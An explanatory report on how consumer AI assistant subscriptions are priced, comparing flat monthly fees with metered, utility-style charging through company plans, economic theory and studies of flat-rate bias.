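# Will consumer AI subscriptions be priced like a utility, and what would lower the monthly bill?

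## What AI assistants cost and what "utility-style pricing" means

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and code, and increasingly carries out tasks for people. The best known are ChatGPT, from OpenAI; Claude, from Anthropic; Gemini, from Google; and Meta AI, from the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. All four have a free version, and each company also sells monthly plans with higher limits. The standard plan costs about $20 a month however much the subscriber uses it. But the company's costs rise with use, because every answer takes time on expensive chips. Some people therefore expect companies to charge by use, as electricity suppliers do. Others expect the fee to stay flat, like a broadband bill, or to be replaced by advertising and bundles with other services.

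In December 2026 an individual in the United States pays these monthly prices, before tax:

| Assistant | Free version | Under $10 | About $20 | $100 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Go, $8 | Plus, $20 | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | None | Pro, $20 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | AI Plus, $4.99 | AI Pro, $19.99 | AI Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 |
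| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | Meta One Core, $7.99 | Meta One Premium, $19.99 | None for individuals |

Most of these figures come from the sellers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the price of Plus, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the three Pro prices, and *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (January 2026) lists the $8 price for Go. Anthropic charges $20 for Claude Pro, or less with annual billing. The $100 for Max is the web price in Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and the price may differ in phone apps. The $200 for Ultra comes from an independent guide, AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*. The figures in Google's row come from its *Get more out of Gemini*.

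Meta's row is the least settled. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* gives the two prices, but Meta still describes the plans as in limited testing, so many Americans may not find them in their apps. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* that Meta's full range runs from $2.99 to $499 a month, though the more expensive plans are for businesses and creators who want things like verified badges and better placement in search.

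The right-hand column has filled up quickly. OpenAI sold individuals three paid plans in January 2026, at $8, $20 and $200, and five by November. The extra money mainly buys more usage. Claude Max costs five times as much as Claude Pro and comes with five times the usage; Ultra, on AI Toolbox's figures, costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly usage. Anthropic is in effect selling usage in $20 blocks with no volume discount. Google's price per unit of usage varies by plan. If the free allowance counts as one unit, AI Plus costs about $2.50 a unit, AI Pro and the cheaper version of Google's Ultra about $5, and the more expensive version about $2.50. These figures are rough because they ignore the better models on the higher plans and the rest of the bundle, such as the 5 terabytes of storage and YouTube subscription that come with AI Pro. Still, a person who moves from the $20 plan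 to the $200 one is already paying by use, in very large steps.

### How the price came to be $20

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and demand soon overloaded its servers. In February 2023 it began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that OpenAI was taking the product down all the time and that he had a "kind of panic attack" because it needed subscriptions. The programmer Simon Willison posted these remarks in 2025. Plus rationed scarce capacity by letting people who paid get in when the free service was full. Priority access at busy times still comes first in OpenAI's list of what Plus subscribers get.

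To choose a price, Turley posted a Google Form on Discord, a group-chat platform, with "the four questions you're supposed to ask on how to price something." He probably meant the four that the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp proposed in 1976. They ask buyers at what price a product would seem so cheap that they would doubt its quality, a bargain, starting to get expensive, and too expensive to consider. The answers give a range of prices that buyers find acceptable. Turley's team was considering a slightly higher price at the time but chose $20.

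Turley's account of the choice does not mention the cost of serving a subscriber. His survey measured the price a self-selected group of enthusiasts would accept for what was then a text chatbot. The rest of the industry then copied that price, and Turley still wonders about the consequences: "did we erase a bunch of market cap by pricing it this way?" Meta started charging later. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*, from May 2026, called its pricing deliberate and noted that $19.99 almost exactly matched the prices of ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro. Four companies with different chips, models and other businesses would be unlikely to arrive at the same price by adding up their costs, so the matching prices are poor evidence of what an assistant costs to run.

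Plus has stayed at $20 since it went on sale in February 2023, so inflation has lowered its real price. US consumer prices rose by roughly 3% a year from early 2023 to late 2025. If they kept to that pace through 2026, they are now about 12% higher than when Plus went on sale three years and ten months ago (1.03 to the power of 3.83 is 1.12). On that assumption, today's $20 is worth about $17.86 in February 2023 dollars, a real price cut of almost 11%. A subscription that had kept up with inflation would now cost $22.40. With inflation at 2.5% a year, the $17.86 becomes about $18.20, and at 3.5% about $17.50.

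What the $20 buys has changed more than its real price. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* said in April that features had multiplied while the price stayed the same. The latest addition came on December 2, when OpenAI gave Plus subscribers everywhere "dots", assistants that keep working for a person between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing an unexpected increase in the internet bill and looking for a better deal, or watching apartment listings for one that fits the budget. Economists would say that the quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of service, has fallen by much more than 11%. How much more depends on what people would pay today for a 2023 chatbot, which is probably very little.

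What subscribers get for a fixed price can also change in the other direction. In an email of September 29, 2026, OpenAI told subscribers to its $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance for coding and work tasks. It later canceled the reduction and doubled the allowance for everyone who had the lower one. The price stayed at $200 throughout. Companies have changed the price itself on cheaper plans. Google brought AI Plus to the United States in January 2026 at $7.99, according to Android Central's *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US*, and now charges $4.99.

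### How many people pay

At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 100 million paid ChatGPT subscriptions and about 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the figures to Business Insider, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* attributes them to Bloomberg. In February the company had reported more than 50 million, which suggests that the number has roughly doubled, though both figures are minimums.

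That comparison mixes two counts. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) pointed out that February's figure covered only consumers, while December's includes the seats that employers buy for their staff, which OpenAI sells at $20 to $125 a month. In February OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews. Adding those gives a starting point of 59 million and growth of about 70% in nine months. That is still fast, but it is approximate because every count is reported as a minimum and OpenAI has not disclosed how the 100 million breaks down or whether it includes education accounts.

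The number of individuals who pay is therefore uncertain. If business seats had stayed at 9 million, there would be about 91 million individual subscribers, or 7.6% of weekly users. If business seats had tripled, there would be about 73 million, or 6.1%. In February the share was a little over 5%, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. In July 2025 it was about 5%, or 35 million people, according to a report by The Information. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) relayed that report but could not immediately verify it. The report also said OpenAI expected 8.5% of users to subscribe by 2030. Even counting all 100 million subscribers, more than nine in ten weekly users pay nothing for ChatGPT.

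Not all subscribers pay $20, either. The 35 million subscribers in July 2025 were on Plus or Pro. A month later, OpenAI launched a low-cost plan called Go in India, then expanded it to 170 more countries, with local prices in some of them. By January 2026, Go was the company's fastest-growing plan. The typical subscriber worldwide may well pay less than $20, though OpenAI has not published an average.

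### The terms of the argument

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer, such as a recipe someone requests from ChatGPT. A *token* is the unit of text companies use to measure that work. It is often part of a word, so "refrigerator" might be two or three tokens. The *API price* is the published price per million tokens that developers pay to use a model directly. Suppose it is $10. A 500-token recipe then costs a developer half a cent, and thirty such answers a day cost $4.50 a month. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, could use three million tokens on a single job. That would cost $30, or 1.5 times the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus.

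*Marginal cost* is what the seller spends to serve one more unit of use, for example on the electricity and chip time to generate one more recipe. It should normally be lower than the API price, which also has to help pay for research, staff and profit. It also varies with the time of day. Another answer costs almost nothing when chips are idle at four in the morning, but when every chip is busy, it makes another user wait, a problem OpenAI had in early 2023. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, so a $20 subscriber who costs $8 to serve leaves a gross margin of 60%.

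A *flat fee* is a monthly price that does not change with use. ChatGPT Plus, for example, costs $20 whether the subscriber asks ten questions or a thousand. *Metered pricing* is a charge for each unit of use. OpenAI bills developers this way for its API, which is separate from any ChatGPT plan. An *allowance* is the amount of use that a flat fee includes before the service slows, switches to a weaker model or stops. In ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI has since September 2026 given Plus subscribers up to three hours a day with its main voice model and subscribers to the $100 plan up to fifteen, with no limit on the $200 plan. A *two-part tariff* is a fixed fee plus a charge for use, or for use beyond an allowance. For example, a Google subscriber who reaches the limit can buy "AI credits" to continue.

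Flat and metered pricing can be combined in a two-part tariff, and some subscribers already have that option because OpenAI sells credits on top of its subscriptions. A Pro subscriber can spend credits on Codex, its coding agent, on ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks, and on ChatGPT inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Credits do not extend the use of every ChatGPT model or feature. OpenAI charges by use where one job can take a great many tokens, and mostly leaves ordinary conversation under a flat fee with a cap. On the $500 plan, the fastest mode uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate, and after that draws on credits at six times the standard rate.

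These arrangements still differ from a household electricity bill because subscribers have to choose to buy credits, which they then spend from a balance. Subscribers who don't buy credits have to wait when they reach a limit, and their monthly bill stays the same.

### Three meanings of "utility"

People who predict that AI will be "priced like a utility" often misunderstand one another, because the word can mean at least three things.

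Some people use "utility-style pricing" to mean metered pricing, as with electricity, where a household pays for each kilowatt-hour it uses, usually on top of a small fixed charge. According to Fritz AI, Turley said that OpenAI's pricing would "significantly evolve" and floated the end of unlimited plans by comparing them to "unlimited electricity". Power companies rarely offer unlimited plans because each extra unit of electricity costs money to supply.

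Others mean something more like broadband, with a flat bill that nearly every household pays and seldom thinks about. In this sense, "utility" means that the service has become ordinary, and the bill depends little on use, at least below a limit that most people never reach. There are reasons to price OpenAI's dots either way. An assistant that watches the household's bills all month is the kind of background service that people are used to having at a fixed price, but it is also the kind of use that could cost the seller the most.

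"Utility" also has a legal meaning. In the United States, a public utility is a company that provides an essential service, often as a local monopoly, under a regulator that approves its rates and can require it to serve everyone in its territory. State commissions regulate electricity this way. No commission sets the price of an AI assistant, and with four large companies selling competing products at $20 a month, the market does not much resemble a local monopoly. People who call AI a utility in this sense are generally arguing that governments should, for example, guarantee access or limit prices. They are only indirectly predicting what anyone will pay.

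Electricity is metered and regulated, and like broadband, it is a bill that nearly every household pays, though the amount is not flat. This combination is probably why electricity causes so much confusion as an analogy. Other services have only some of these features. For much of the twentieth century, many American households paid a flat monthly rate for unlimited, unmetered local calls, and a state commission controlled the telephone company's prices. Cloud computing, which businesses rent by the hour or the second, is metered but has no rate regulator. Broadband has moved in and out of utility-style regulation. The Federal Communications Commission put it under telephone-style rules in 2015 and again in 2024, but a later commission repealed the first set and a federal appeals court struck down the second. The commission declined to set prices even in the orders that imposed those rules.

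Two people can therefore agree that AI is becoming a utility but expect opposite kinds of bill. One may expect a heavy user to pay ten times as much as a light one, while the other expects both to pay the same routine fee. Evidence for one claim may also not support another. The fact that a billion people now rely on these assistants is a fair argument that the bill will become routine, and perhaps that regulators will take an interest, but it gives a company no particular reason to charge by usage. The cost of the tokens used in a long agent task does give it a reason, even if only a few hobbyists ever run such tasks.

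An assistant funded by advertising would be more like broadcast television than a utility in any of these senses. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction. It announced in January that it would test ads in the free version and in Go in the United States, and by late April Fritz AI listed both as carrying ads.

For subscribers, much of the practical difference between metered and flat pricing is who pays for heavy use. Heavy users pay for it themselves under metered pricing, while a flat fee spreads the cost across everyone on the plan, including someone who asks for a recipe twice a week.

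## The case for charging by use, like electricity

The most prominent people arguing that heavy users should pay for what they use are people who sell AI. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference run by the investment firm BlackRock that the business of every company offering AI models "is going to look like selling tokens." He expected intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water" that people buy "on a meter". Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* has the transcript.

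Altman's argument starts from how much AI use can vary. A customer can choose a large or small model and let it reason briefly or at length. The model can run in the background all month, or only on request for people who want to pay less. Altman imagined customers someday spending billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. It is hard to see how one monthly price could cover this whole range.

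He also argued that OpenAI was always short of computing capacity. If that continued, he said, the company might have to turn customers away, the price might rise until mostly rich people could pay it, or society might end up deciding centrally which uses get the chips. He would rather build enough capacity to "flood the market". Charging by use suits that plan because the company earns more when people use more, and can spend the money on capacity. Under a flat fee, extra use by a subscriber raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

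In the same talk Altman said he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the energy industry that, he admitted, "didn't quite work". That goal is compatible with charging by use if the price of a token keeps falling while people buy far more tokens. But if AI became too cheap to meter, companies would have little reason to meter it. Altman was also describing his whole business, including corporate customers, to an audience interested in financing data centers, so his remarks are better evidence about how businesses will be billed for AI than about how households will be.

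A few days later, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, compared consumer plans to electricity. Briefly's *OpenAI is rethinking ChatGPT pricing* quotes him as saying "It's possible that in the current era, having an unlimited plan" is like having unlimited electricity, which "just doesn't make sense." Some reports, including DigitalToday's, left out "it's possible" and had him calling unlimited plans senseless. He also said that OpenAI had "stumbled into" subscriptions, which suggests that he does not regard them as permanent.

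### Why heavy users are a problem for a flat fee

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month, so the seller takes in $2,000. Ninety of them use the assistant lightly and cost $5 each to serve. The other ten run long tasks and cost $100 each. The total cost is $1,450, an average of $14.50 per subscriber, and the seller keeps $550. If 20 of the 100 were heavy users, the total cost would be $2,400, an average of $24, and the seller would lose $400 a month. The plan starts losing money once 16 of the 100 are heavy users.

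Raising the price may not help. At $25, the group with 20 heavy users would bring in $2,500 and cost $2,400. But the light users get the least for their money, so they are the most likely to leave. If 20 of them leave, the remaining 80 subscribers bring in $2,000 and cost $2,300. Economists call this adverse selection, and health insurers face it when healthy people drop their coverage.

A flat fee can also encourage wasteful use. Once someone has paid it, another long task costs them nothing extra, so they may start one that is worth ten cents to them but costs the seller $3. Charging by use would discourage that task but not one worth $10 to them.

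In the original group of 100, the seller could instead charge everyone a fixed $5.50 and bill their use at cost. It would still take in $2,000 and keep $550, and it would keep $550 even with 20 heavy users. Heavy users would pay $105.50 each, but the 90 light users would pay $10.50, a little over half of what they pay now. For consumers, that saving is probably the best argument for a meter. The example assumes that the seller passes the saving on and that heavy users would still want $100 of use if they had to pay for it, though many would cut back.

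The $100 heavy user is hypothetical but plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran coding and agent tasks on paid plans until it reached the weekly limits. It found that a fully used $200 plan could supply as much as $14,000 worth of tokens at API prices from OpenAI and roughly $8,000 worth from Anthropic, TechSpot reported in June 2026. Those figures overstate the cost because API prices include a margin. SemiAnalysis's break-even estimates are more useful: about 20% of the allowance on Claude Pro and 11.4% on ChatGPT Plus. If cost rises in proportion to use, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost about $100 a month on Claude Pro and $175 on Plus. These are one firm's estimates, and the companies have since changed their models and limits. An allowance at least limits the loss on each subscriber, which an unlimited plan would not.

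In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan, although he had chosen the price himself and expected a profit (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman floats credit-based pricing model for ChatGPT*, 2025). A plan that costs ten times the standard one and promises far more use will mostly attract people who intend to use it heavily.

### What economic theory recommends

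*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out what a profit-maximizing seller should charge. It assumes one seller with no competitors and a constant cost per token. Buyers know how much they value the service, but the seller does not. Each buyer has many tasks, and each extra token used on a task improves the result by less than the one before.

Buyers could differ in so many ways that the problem would normally be too complex to solve. The paper simplifies it by using a standard formula from economics for the value of a task to the buyer: w × x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ. Here w is how much the buyer cares about the task, x and y are the input and output tokens spent on it, z is the tokens spent on customizing the model, and b is the model's quality without customization. The exponents α, β and γ are positive and add up to less than one, which produces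 the diminishing returns.

With this formula, a single number, θ, can describe a buyer's whole list of tasks. In the paper's worked example, θ equals w√s, where w is the value the buyer places on each task and s is the share of all possible tasks that the buyer needs done. A lawyer with 25 tasks has the same θ as a student with 100 if the lawyer values each task twice as much. Both would buy the same plan, and the seller does not need to know what either of them uses it for.

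The seller would like to charge each buyer whatever the service is worth to them, but a heavy user can always choose the plan meant for light users. The seller therefore includes less in the small plan than it otherwise would, and offers heavier users a better rate on a larger one. It improves the plan for buyers of type θ until the cost of a further improvement equals θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), where F(θ) is the share of buyers below θ and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. The second term is subtracted because a better small plan forces the seller to charge every heavier user less. For the lightest users the expression is negative, so the seller earns most by not serving them.

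Bergemann and colleagues show that a menu of two-part tariffs gives the seller this maximum profit. In each tariff, the price per token is the cost times θ, divided by the expression above. The table shows this price for three buyers in their example, rescaled so that one unit of tokens costs the seller $1.

| Buyer | Units bought | Fixed fee | Price per unit | Total bill | Average price per unit |
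|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (θ = 1/2) | 1 | $1.33 | $2.00 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Medium (θ = 2/3) | 4 | $2.67 | $1.33 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Heaviest (θ = 1) | 94 | $11.33 | $1.00 | $105.33 | $1.12 |

The heaviest buyer pays by far the largest bill but the lowest price per unit. About a third of that buyer's tokens go on customizing the model, which few households would do. The abstract's phrase "higher markups for more intensive users" is confusing because, in the paper's formulas, the markup per token falls as use rises, while the fixed fee and the total bill go up. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a plain-language interview with Smolin, explains more clearly that heavy users pay more overall but may pay less per token.

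This is less encouraging for light users than the earlier arithmetic. The light buyer pays $3.33 for tokens that cost $1, and a little over half of the potential buyers in the example, those with θ below one-third, get no service. The economists' model leaves out competitors, as well as the free versions and advertising that companies use to serve such people in practice. When the economists add cheap open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, light users switch to those and the seller cuts its prices for users in the middle.

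The theory also supports ending unlimited plans more strongly than it supports a bill that changes every month. In the March 2026 revision of *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the best contract is a committed spend. The buyer pays for a budget, then spends it on different kinds of tokens, each priced at cost. Bergemann and colleagues' conference slides describe a list of budgets, each with its own price. A household that pays $20 every month for a fixed budget of tokens has the same bill each month, with a limit on use.

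Zhong (2025) reaches a similar result from a different starting point in *Token Is All You Price*. In his model, users differ in how much they mind waiting, and the seller earns most by offering everyone the same model and varying only the cap on tokens. The seller has to count tokens to enforce the cap, but does not have to bill for each one.

The choice between a budget and a meter depends on how well buyers can predict their use. The Smolin model assumes they know exactly how much they will use, but real buyers may not, and their needs change. According to The Decoder, Altman said in January 2025 that many customers were asking for usage-based pricing because they might need to spend "$1,000 on compute" in some months and very little in others. A fixed budget suits these customers badly, though it is unclear how many of them there are outside business and programming.

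Some real prices closely resemble the theory, as Smolin thinks, but consumer plans fit it less closely than he suggests. When TSE published the interview, Anthropic sold its $200 plan as "Max 20x", which implied twenty times the usage of the $20 plan for ten times the price. The model predicts this kind of volume discount, but the discount was gone by December.

### Where companies have begun to meter

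The biggest change so far came at GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub. Copilot used to count "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of these sessions and that the old system was "no longer sustainable". According to Neowin's *It's official* (2026), use had grown so quickly that Microsoft paused new sign-ups for several individual plans.

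Since June 1, 2026, GitHub Copilot subscribers have spent credits according to the tokens they use, at each model's API price. The monthly prices did not change. The $10 plan came with $10 of credits and the $39 plan with $39, so subscribers were in effect prepaying for tokens at the list price, with no discount for buying the larger plan. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the user types still did not use credits. Users who run out of credits can no longer continue on a cheaper model. To keep going, they have to set a budget for extra spending, which GitHub bills at the end of the month.

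Many users doubted the credits would last, so before the change took effect, GitHub added more usage to both plans at the same price and introduced a larger plan called Max. Programmers are used to paying for computing by the unit, yet they still pushed the company toward bigger allowances.

Copilot's individual customers write software. OpenAI came a little closer to the general public in April 2026, when it began pricing Codex, its coding agent, by tokens instead of messages, including for people on the ordinary Plus plan. Subscribers who only chat would not have noticed the change. OpenAI quotes the prices in credits, but Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that they appear to match the API prices exactly.

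Claude Pro is the clearest case of charging by use on an ordinary consumer plan. The $20 plan doesn't include Anthropic's Fable models, so Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use them. Notebookcheck complained in September that the newest Fable appeared in every paying customer's list of models, but subscribers to the most popular plan had to pay extra to use it. People on the $100 plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. According to the independent guide claudefa.st (2026), this arrangement has been permanent since July 20, and Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

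At those rates, a question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 4.5 cents. Ten a day would add $13.50 to the $20 subscription over a 30-day month. An agent job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $15. So a Pro subscriber who wants the best model for everyday questions is already paying by use, while one who is happy with the other models pays only the $20.

Some consumer subscriptions now also offer optional paid top-ups. According to Anthropic, a Claude subscriber who has turned on credits can keep working after reaching a usage limit, paying API prices until the credits run out or the bill reaches a monthly cap.

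### "Credit anxiety" and the replies to it

In March 2025 Altman suggested on X that OpenAI could turn the $20 ChatGPT subscription into a balance of credits, which people would spend on particular models or on features such as Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports. Anyone who ran out could buy more. Many subscribers disliked the idea. Users replied that they would suffer from "credit anxiety", holding back from using ChatGPT for fear of running out. Some compared the credits to arcade tokens, and others worried about losing unused ones at the end of the month.

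These social media replies are weak evidence about the typical subscriber, though they probably came from enthusiasts, who might have been expected to like the flexibility. The Decoder also reported that users instead wanted OpenAI to keep the existing plans, let people buy extra usage when they need it, and add a plan at $50 to $70. OpenAI has since done something similar by offering optional credits and a $100 plan.

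The objection is strongest for small requests. If a recipe costs half a cent, deciding whether to ask for it is a bigger burden than paying for it. With other services too, people often choose a flat fee even when paying by use would cost them less. Economists call this flat-rate bias.

One response is to let people cap their spending. Copilot charges individuals nothing extra unless they set a budget, and Claude has its monthly ceiling. A cap removes the fear of a shocking bill, but it does little to reduce the hesitation and may make it worse. Someone with $3 left on the 20th of the month has more reason to ration questions than someone with no cap.

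Another option is to let software save the user money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and keeping the reasoning short. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a related arrangement, in which a company sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user can accept the default, change it or leave. In this model, the default affects how much reasoning users end up with only if they value not having to change it. Otherwise they get the amount they would have chosen themselves.

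Most people with credit anxiety presumably value not having to adjust settings, so the company's default would matter a great deal to them. A company that earns a margin on every token has a reason to set that default high, while one that charges a flat fee has a reason to favor cheap models and short answers. Electricity suppliers can't control usage in this way, because they don't decide how long the oven stays on. An AI company both sells the tokens and designs the product that uses them, and a subscriber can't easily tell whether an answer needed 500 tokens or 5,000. Automatic choice would be a better reply if the user could set a target, such as $10 a month, and the company had to work within it.

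Prices might also fall so far that people stop tracking what they spend. That could well happen for ordinary chat, but it would weaken the case for metering chat, since offering it for a flat fee would then cost the seller very little. Metering makes more sense for agent jobs that cost dollars, which are also the jobs that make heavy users expensive to serve. A company could quote a price before starting each job, as a mechanic does, and the user would face one decision per job.

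Another worry is about people who cannot pay. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* called the image of a meter "nightmarish". Light users who subscribe today could easily pay less than $20 with a meter, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so any meter would raise their price. OpenAI does not seem to want that. DigitalToday reported that Turley was looking at options such as advertising for people who can't afford a subscription, which would mean metering only those who can.

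### What would show this view right

The clearest sign of a move to utility pricing would be a large provider making a metered plan its default for individuals. A new subscriber's bill would then rise with ordinary use, even if they hadn't chosen to buy credits. Even Copilot doesn't do this, because an individual's bill stays at $10 or $39 until they set a budget for more. OpenAI has changed its pricing a lot in 2026, as Turley said it would, but the changes included new flat plans for individuals at $100 and $500.

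An earlier sign could be OpenAI or Google following Anthropic in leaving their best models out of the $20 plan, or OpenAI charging credits for its always-on "dots". Stronger evidence would be large numbers of people who never write code buying credits every month. If Anthropic moved Fable back into Claude Pro's allowance, that would count against the view. A smaller allowance at the same price would be harder to interpret, because it could push subscribers toward either credits or the next flat plan up.

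## The case for a flat monthly fee, like a phone plan

The charge-by-use arrangements described so far all add to a fixed monthly price. People who expect the flat fee to last think most customers want to know in advance what they will pay. A company can offer that and still control its costs by limiting how much a subscriber uses instead of billing for it.

This view has two versions. In one, the monthly fee falls because cheaper models let companies sell today's $20 service for $8 or $5. Google's price cut for AI Plus is an example. In the other, the fee stays near $20 while the service grows. A household that is happy with today's chatbot saves money only in the first version, while one that wants an assistant to watch its bills all month might do better in the second. Both could happen at once on different plans, but so far ChatGPT Plus fits the second better.

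### Why people choose a fixed bill

Much of the evidence comes from telephone service. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, studied how households chose among five local calling plans, using a 1984 survey of 434 households in Pennsylvania. Three plans charged a flat fee for unlimited calls within a smaller or larger area. The other two charged for calls. One of these was much like an AI plan with credits, since a fixed charge covered calls up to a certain value and the household paid for each call after that.

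People who expect to talk a lot have a good reason to pick a flat plan, and being on a flat plan gives people a reason to talk more. Comparing bills across plans would therefore not have been enough, so the economists estimated the choice of plan together with the number and length of calls. They found that households valued flat plans more even when the bill would have been the same either way, which is the flat-rate bias mentioned earlier.

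In *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) compared what more than 10,000 customers of a European internet provider paid with what the same use would have cost on the provider's other tariffs. They made the comparison over several months so that one unusual month would not decide the result. More customers overpaid by choosing the flat rate than by paying for use.

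The customers who overpaid on a metered tariff were more likely to leave the provider, while those who overpaid on the flat rate were not noticeably more likely to leave. So a light user on a flat plan is profitable and tends to stay, whereas a surprisingly large metered bill brings in extra money but may drive the customer away.

In the best known of the three studies, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier tracked the attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went about 4.3 times, so each visit cost them more than $17. A ten-visit pass cost $100, or $10 a visit. About 80% of the monthly members would have paid less for the same visits without a contract, and the average member could have saved about $600 over the whole membership.

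Researchers usually give three explanations for this behavior. One is that a flat fee insures people against an unusually expensive month. Suppose a household's metered AI bill would be $10 in eleven months of the year and $60 in the other. It would pay $170 for the year on the metered plan and $240 on a $20 monthly subscription, so subscribing would mean spending an extra $70 to avoid a single $60 bill, which is poor insurance. The subscription would be much better insurance if an agent left running by mistake could produce a $600 bill, though a spending cap on a metered plan would protect the household just as well.

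Another explanation is that people dislike watching a meter run. Researchers call this the taxi-meter effect, because passengers enjoy a ride less when they watch the fare climb. The "credit anxiety" of ChatGPT users is much the same complaint. With a flat fee, asking another question adds nothing to the bill.

People also overestimate how much they will use a service. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed gym members, who expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went. A new subscriber who plans to learn Spanish with ChatGPT every evening may be making the same mistake. In the earlier example, thirty short answers a day cost $4.50 a month at API prices, so many people who pay $20 and only chat could be overpaying because they expected to use it more. It's hard to be sure, because the $20 also buys better models and other features.

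The bias should fade as people see their own usage if it comes from overestimating that usage, but it will probably last if it comes from a dislike of meters. There is some evidence that customers learn. *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?* (Miravete, 2003) found that after a Kentucky telephone company offered a new metered option in 1986, households switched plans even to save small amounts. These studies are good evidence that many people will pay extra for a flat bill, but much weaker evidence that an AI company can afford to offer one, because none of them concerns AI and in all of them heavy users cost the seller fairly little to serve.

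### Odlyzko's argument that pricing gets simpler

In *Internet Pricing and the History of Communications* (2001), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found a recurring pattern across mail, the telegraph, the telephone and the internet. Quality rose, prices fell and became simpler, and people used each service so much more that total revenue grew.

British postage is a good example of a switch to flat pricing. Before 1840 the Post Office charged by distance and by the number of sheets in a letter. The reformer Rowland Hill calculated that carrying a letter from London to Edinburgh cost about one thirty-sixth of a penny, so distance hardly affected the cost. Most of the expense came from handling letters and from working out and collecting the charges. The Post Office then adopted a single rate of one penny for a letter of up to half an ounce, anywhere in the country.

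Odlyzko accepted that complicated prices can raise more revenue and make better use of a network's capacity, as they do for airlines. But he thought customers' desire for simplicity outweighs these advantages as a service becomes cheaper and people use it more often. He also estimated that use typically rises by 50% to 200% when customers move from metered to flat pricing, which a company that wants people to form a habit may welcome.

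Flat fees can also raise revenue because they are a form of bundling. Suppose Ann would pay $15 a month for help with cooking and $5 for help with homework, while Ben would pay $5 and $15. If a company sells the two services separately, it does best by charging $15 for each, and takes in $30. If it sells them together for $20, Ann and Ben both subscribe and the company takes in $40.

That example assumes serving customers costs nothing. If each service costs the company c dollars per customer, selling the services separately earns 30 − 2c and the bundle earns 40 − 4c, so the bundle earns more only when c is below $5. At $6, the bundle earns $16 and separate sales earn $18, because the bundle gives Ann homework help that she values at less than it costs the company to provide.

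The main difficulty in applying Odlyzko's argument to AI is that a long agent job uses a lot of chip time, while one more telephone call on an idle line costs almost nothing. His two conditions, low cost and frequent use, fit ordinary chat well but agent jobs rather badly. His history also supports simple prices more than flat monthly ones. The penny post was easy for anyone to understand, but it was still metered, because Victorians bought a stamp for every letter.

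### How a flat-fee plan limits use

The simplest limit is a cap on messages. According to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), free ChatGPT users in June 2026 could send the default model 10 messages every five hours before OpenAI moved them to a weaker one. Plus subscribers could send up to 1,280 a day, or nearly one a minute around the clock, a cap so high that few people would ever notice it.

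A message cap is easy to understand, but like Copilot's old request count, it treats a recipe and a 300-page report the same. Companies have been moving instead to compute budgets, which roughly measure how much work each request takes. On May 20, 2026, Google emailed AI Pro subscribers to say that their limits would now depend on the prompt's complexity, the features they used and the chat's length. A subscriber posted the email in *Usage limits in gemini ai pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Google also stopped including 1,000 AI credits a month in the plan, but it still sells credits to people who want more.

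OpenAI is making a similar change in December. Until now, Codex and ChatGPT Work have shared one allowance, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations have had their own limits. Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that someone could use up their Codex allowance building an app and still discuss ideas with ChatGPT's reasoning models. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* describes a single replacement allowance for all three, measured in tokens. Chats with Instant, the quick everyday model, don't count toward it.

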